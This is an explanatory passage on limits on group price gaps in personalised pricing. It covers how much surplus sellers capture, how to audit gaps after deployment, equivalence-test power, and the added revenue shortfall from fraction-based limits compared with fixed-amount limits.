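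A seller that must match price distributions across groups gives up little. In one example with equal groups and no costs, it captured at least 95% of the possible gains from trade, compared with less than 40% at its best uniform price. That example assumes the seller knows what each customer would pay, which no real seller does, but Strack and Yang find a similar pattern in an example where the seller has only a noisy estimate. When the seller has very good data, matching price distributions protects customers much less than a uniform price does.

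### Checking prices after deployment

A retailer can meet the limit on the first day and later exceed it because its mix of customers has changed. At prices of 53.75 and 43.75, the gap is 4. If an advertising campaign then changes the mix so that 80% of women and 20% of men have the purchase history, the gap rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The gap can reappear among new customers even when the mix of customers stays roughly the same. In the Swedish data, the demand estimate that removed the gap among the people it was fitted to left one among the people held back for testing. A retailer should measure the gap among customers who were not in the training data, and do so again whenever it retrains the model or its customers change. It should also check the highest prices quoted in each group, because a tactic such as quoting a few men 840 would barely affect purchase rates.

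The retailer also has reason to aim below the limit. If the true gap is exactly 4, an auditor who samples 400 women and 400 men and uses the equivalence test would pass the retailer only about 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the retailer would need to cut the true gap to about 3.3, which would reduce profit from 11.02 to 10.90.

Sellers that are still learning about demand lose further revenue, because a limit on the gap restricts the prices they can experiment with. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models*, compare a seller's revenue with what it would have earned if it had known demand from the start. In ordinary price experiments, the shortfall grows with the square root of the number of selling periods. If the limit is a fraction of the gap that would exist without it, the shortfall grows with the number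 of periods to the power 4/5, because the seller first has to discover the unrestricted gap. With 100 times as many periods, the shortfall is about 10 times as large in ordinary experiments and 40 times as large under the limit.

A limit set as an amount of money avoids this extra cost, since the seller knows it in advance. Chen, Lyu and colleagues still prefer the fraction because a regulator can apply the same one to every product. But a fixed amount is much easier to monitor, because an auditor can compare it directly with the prices customers saw. To check a fraction, the auditor has to estimate what the seller would have charged without the rule.
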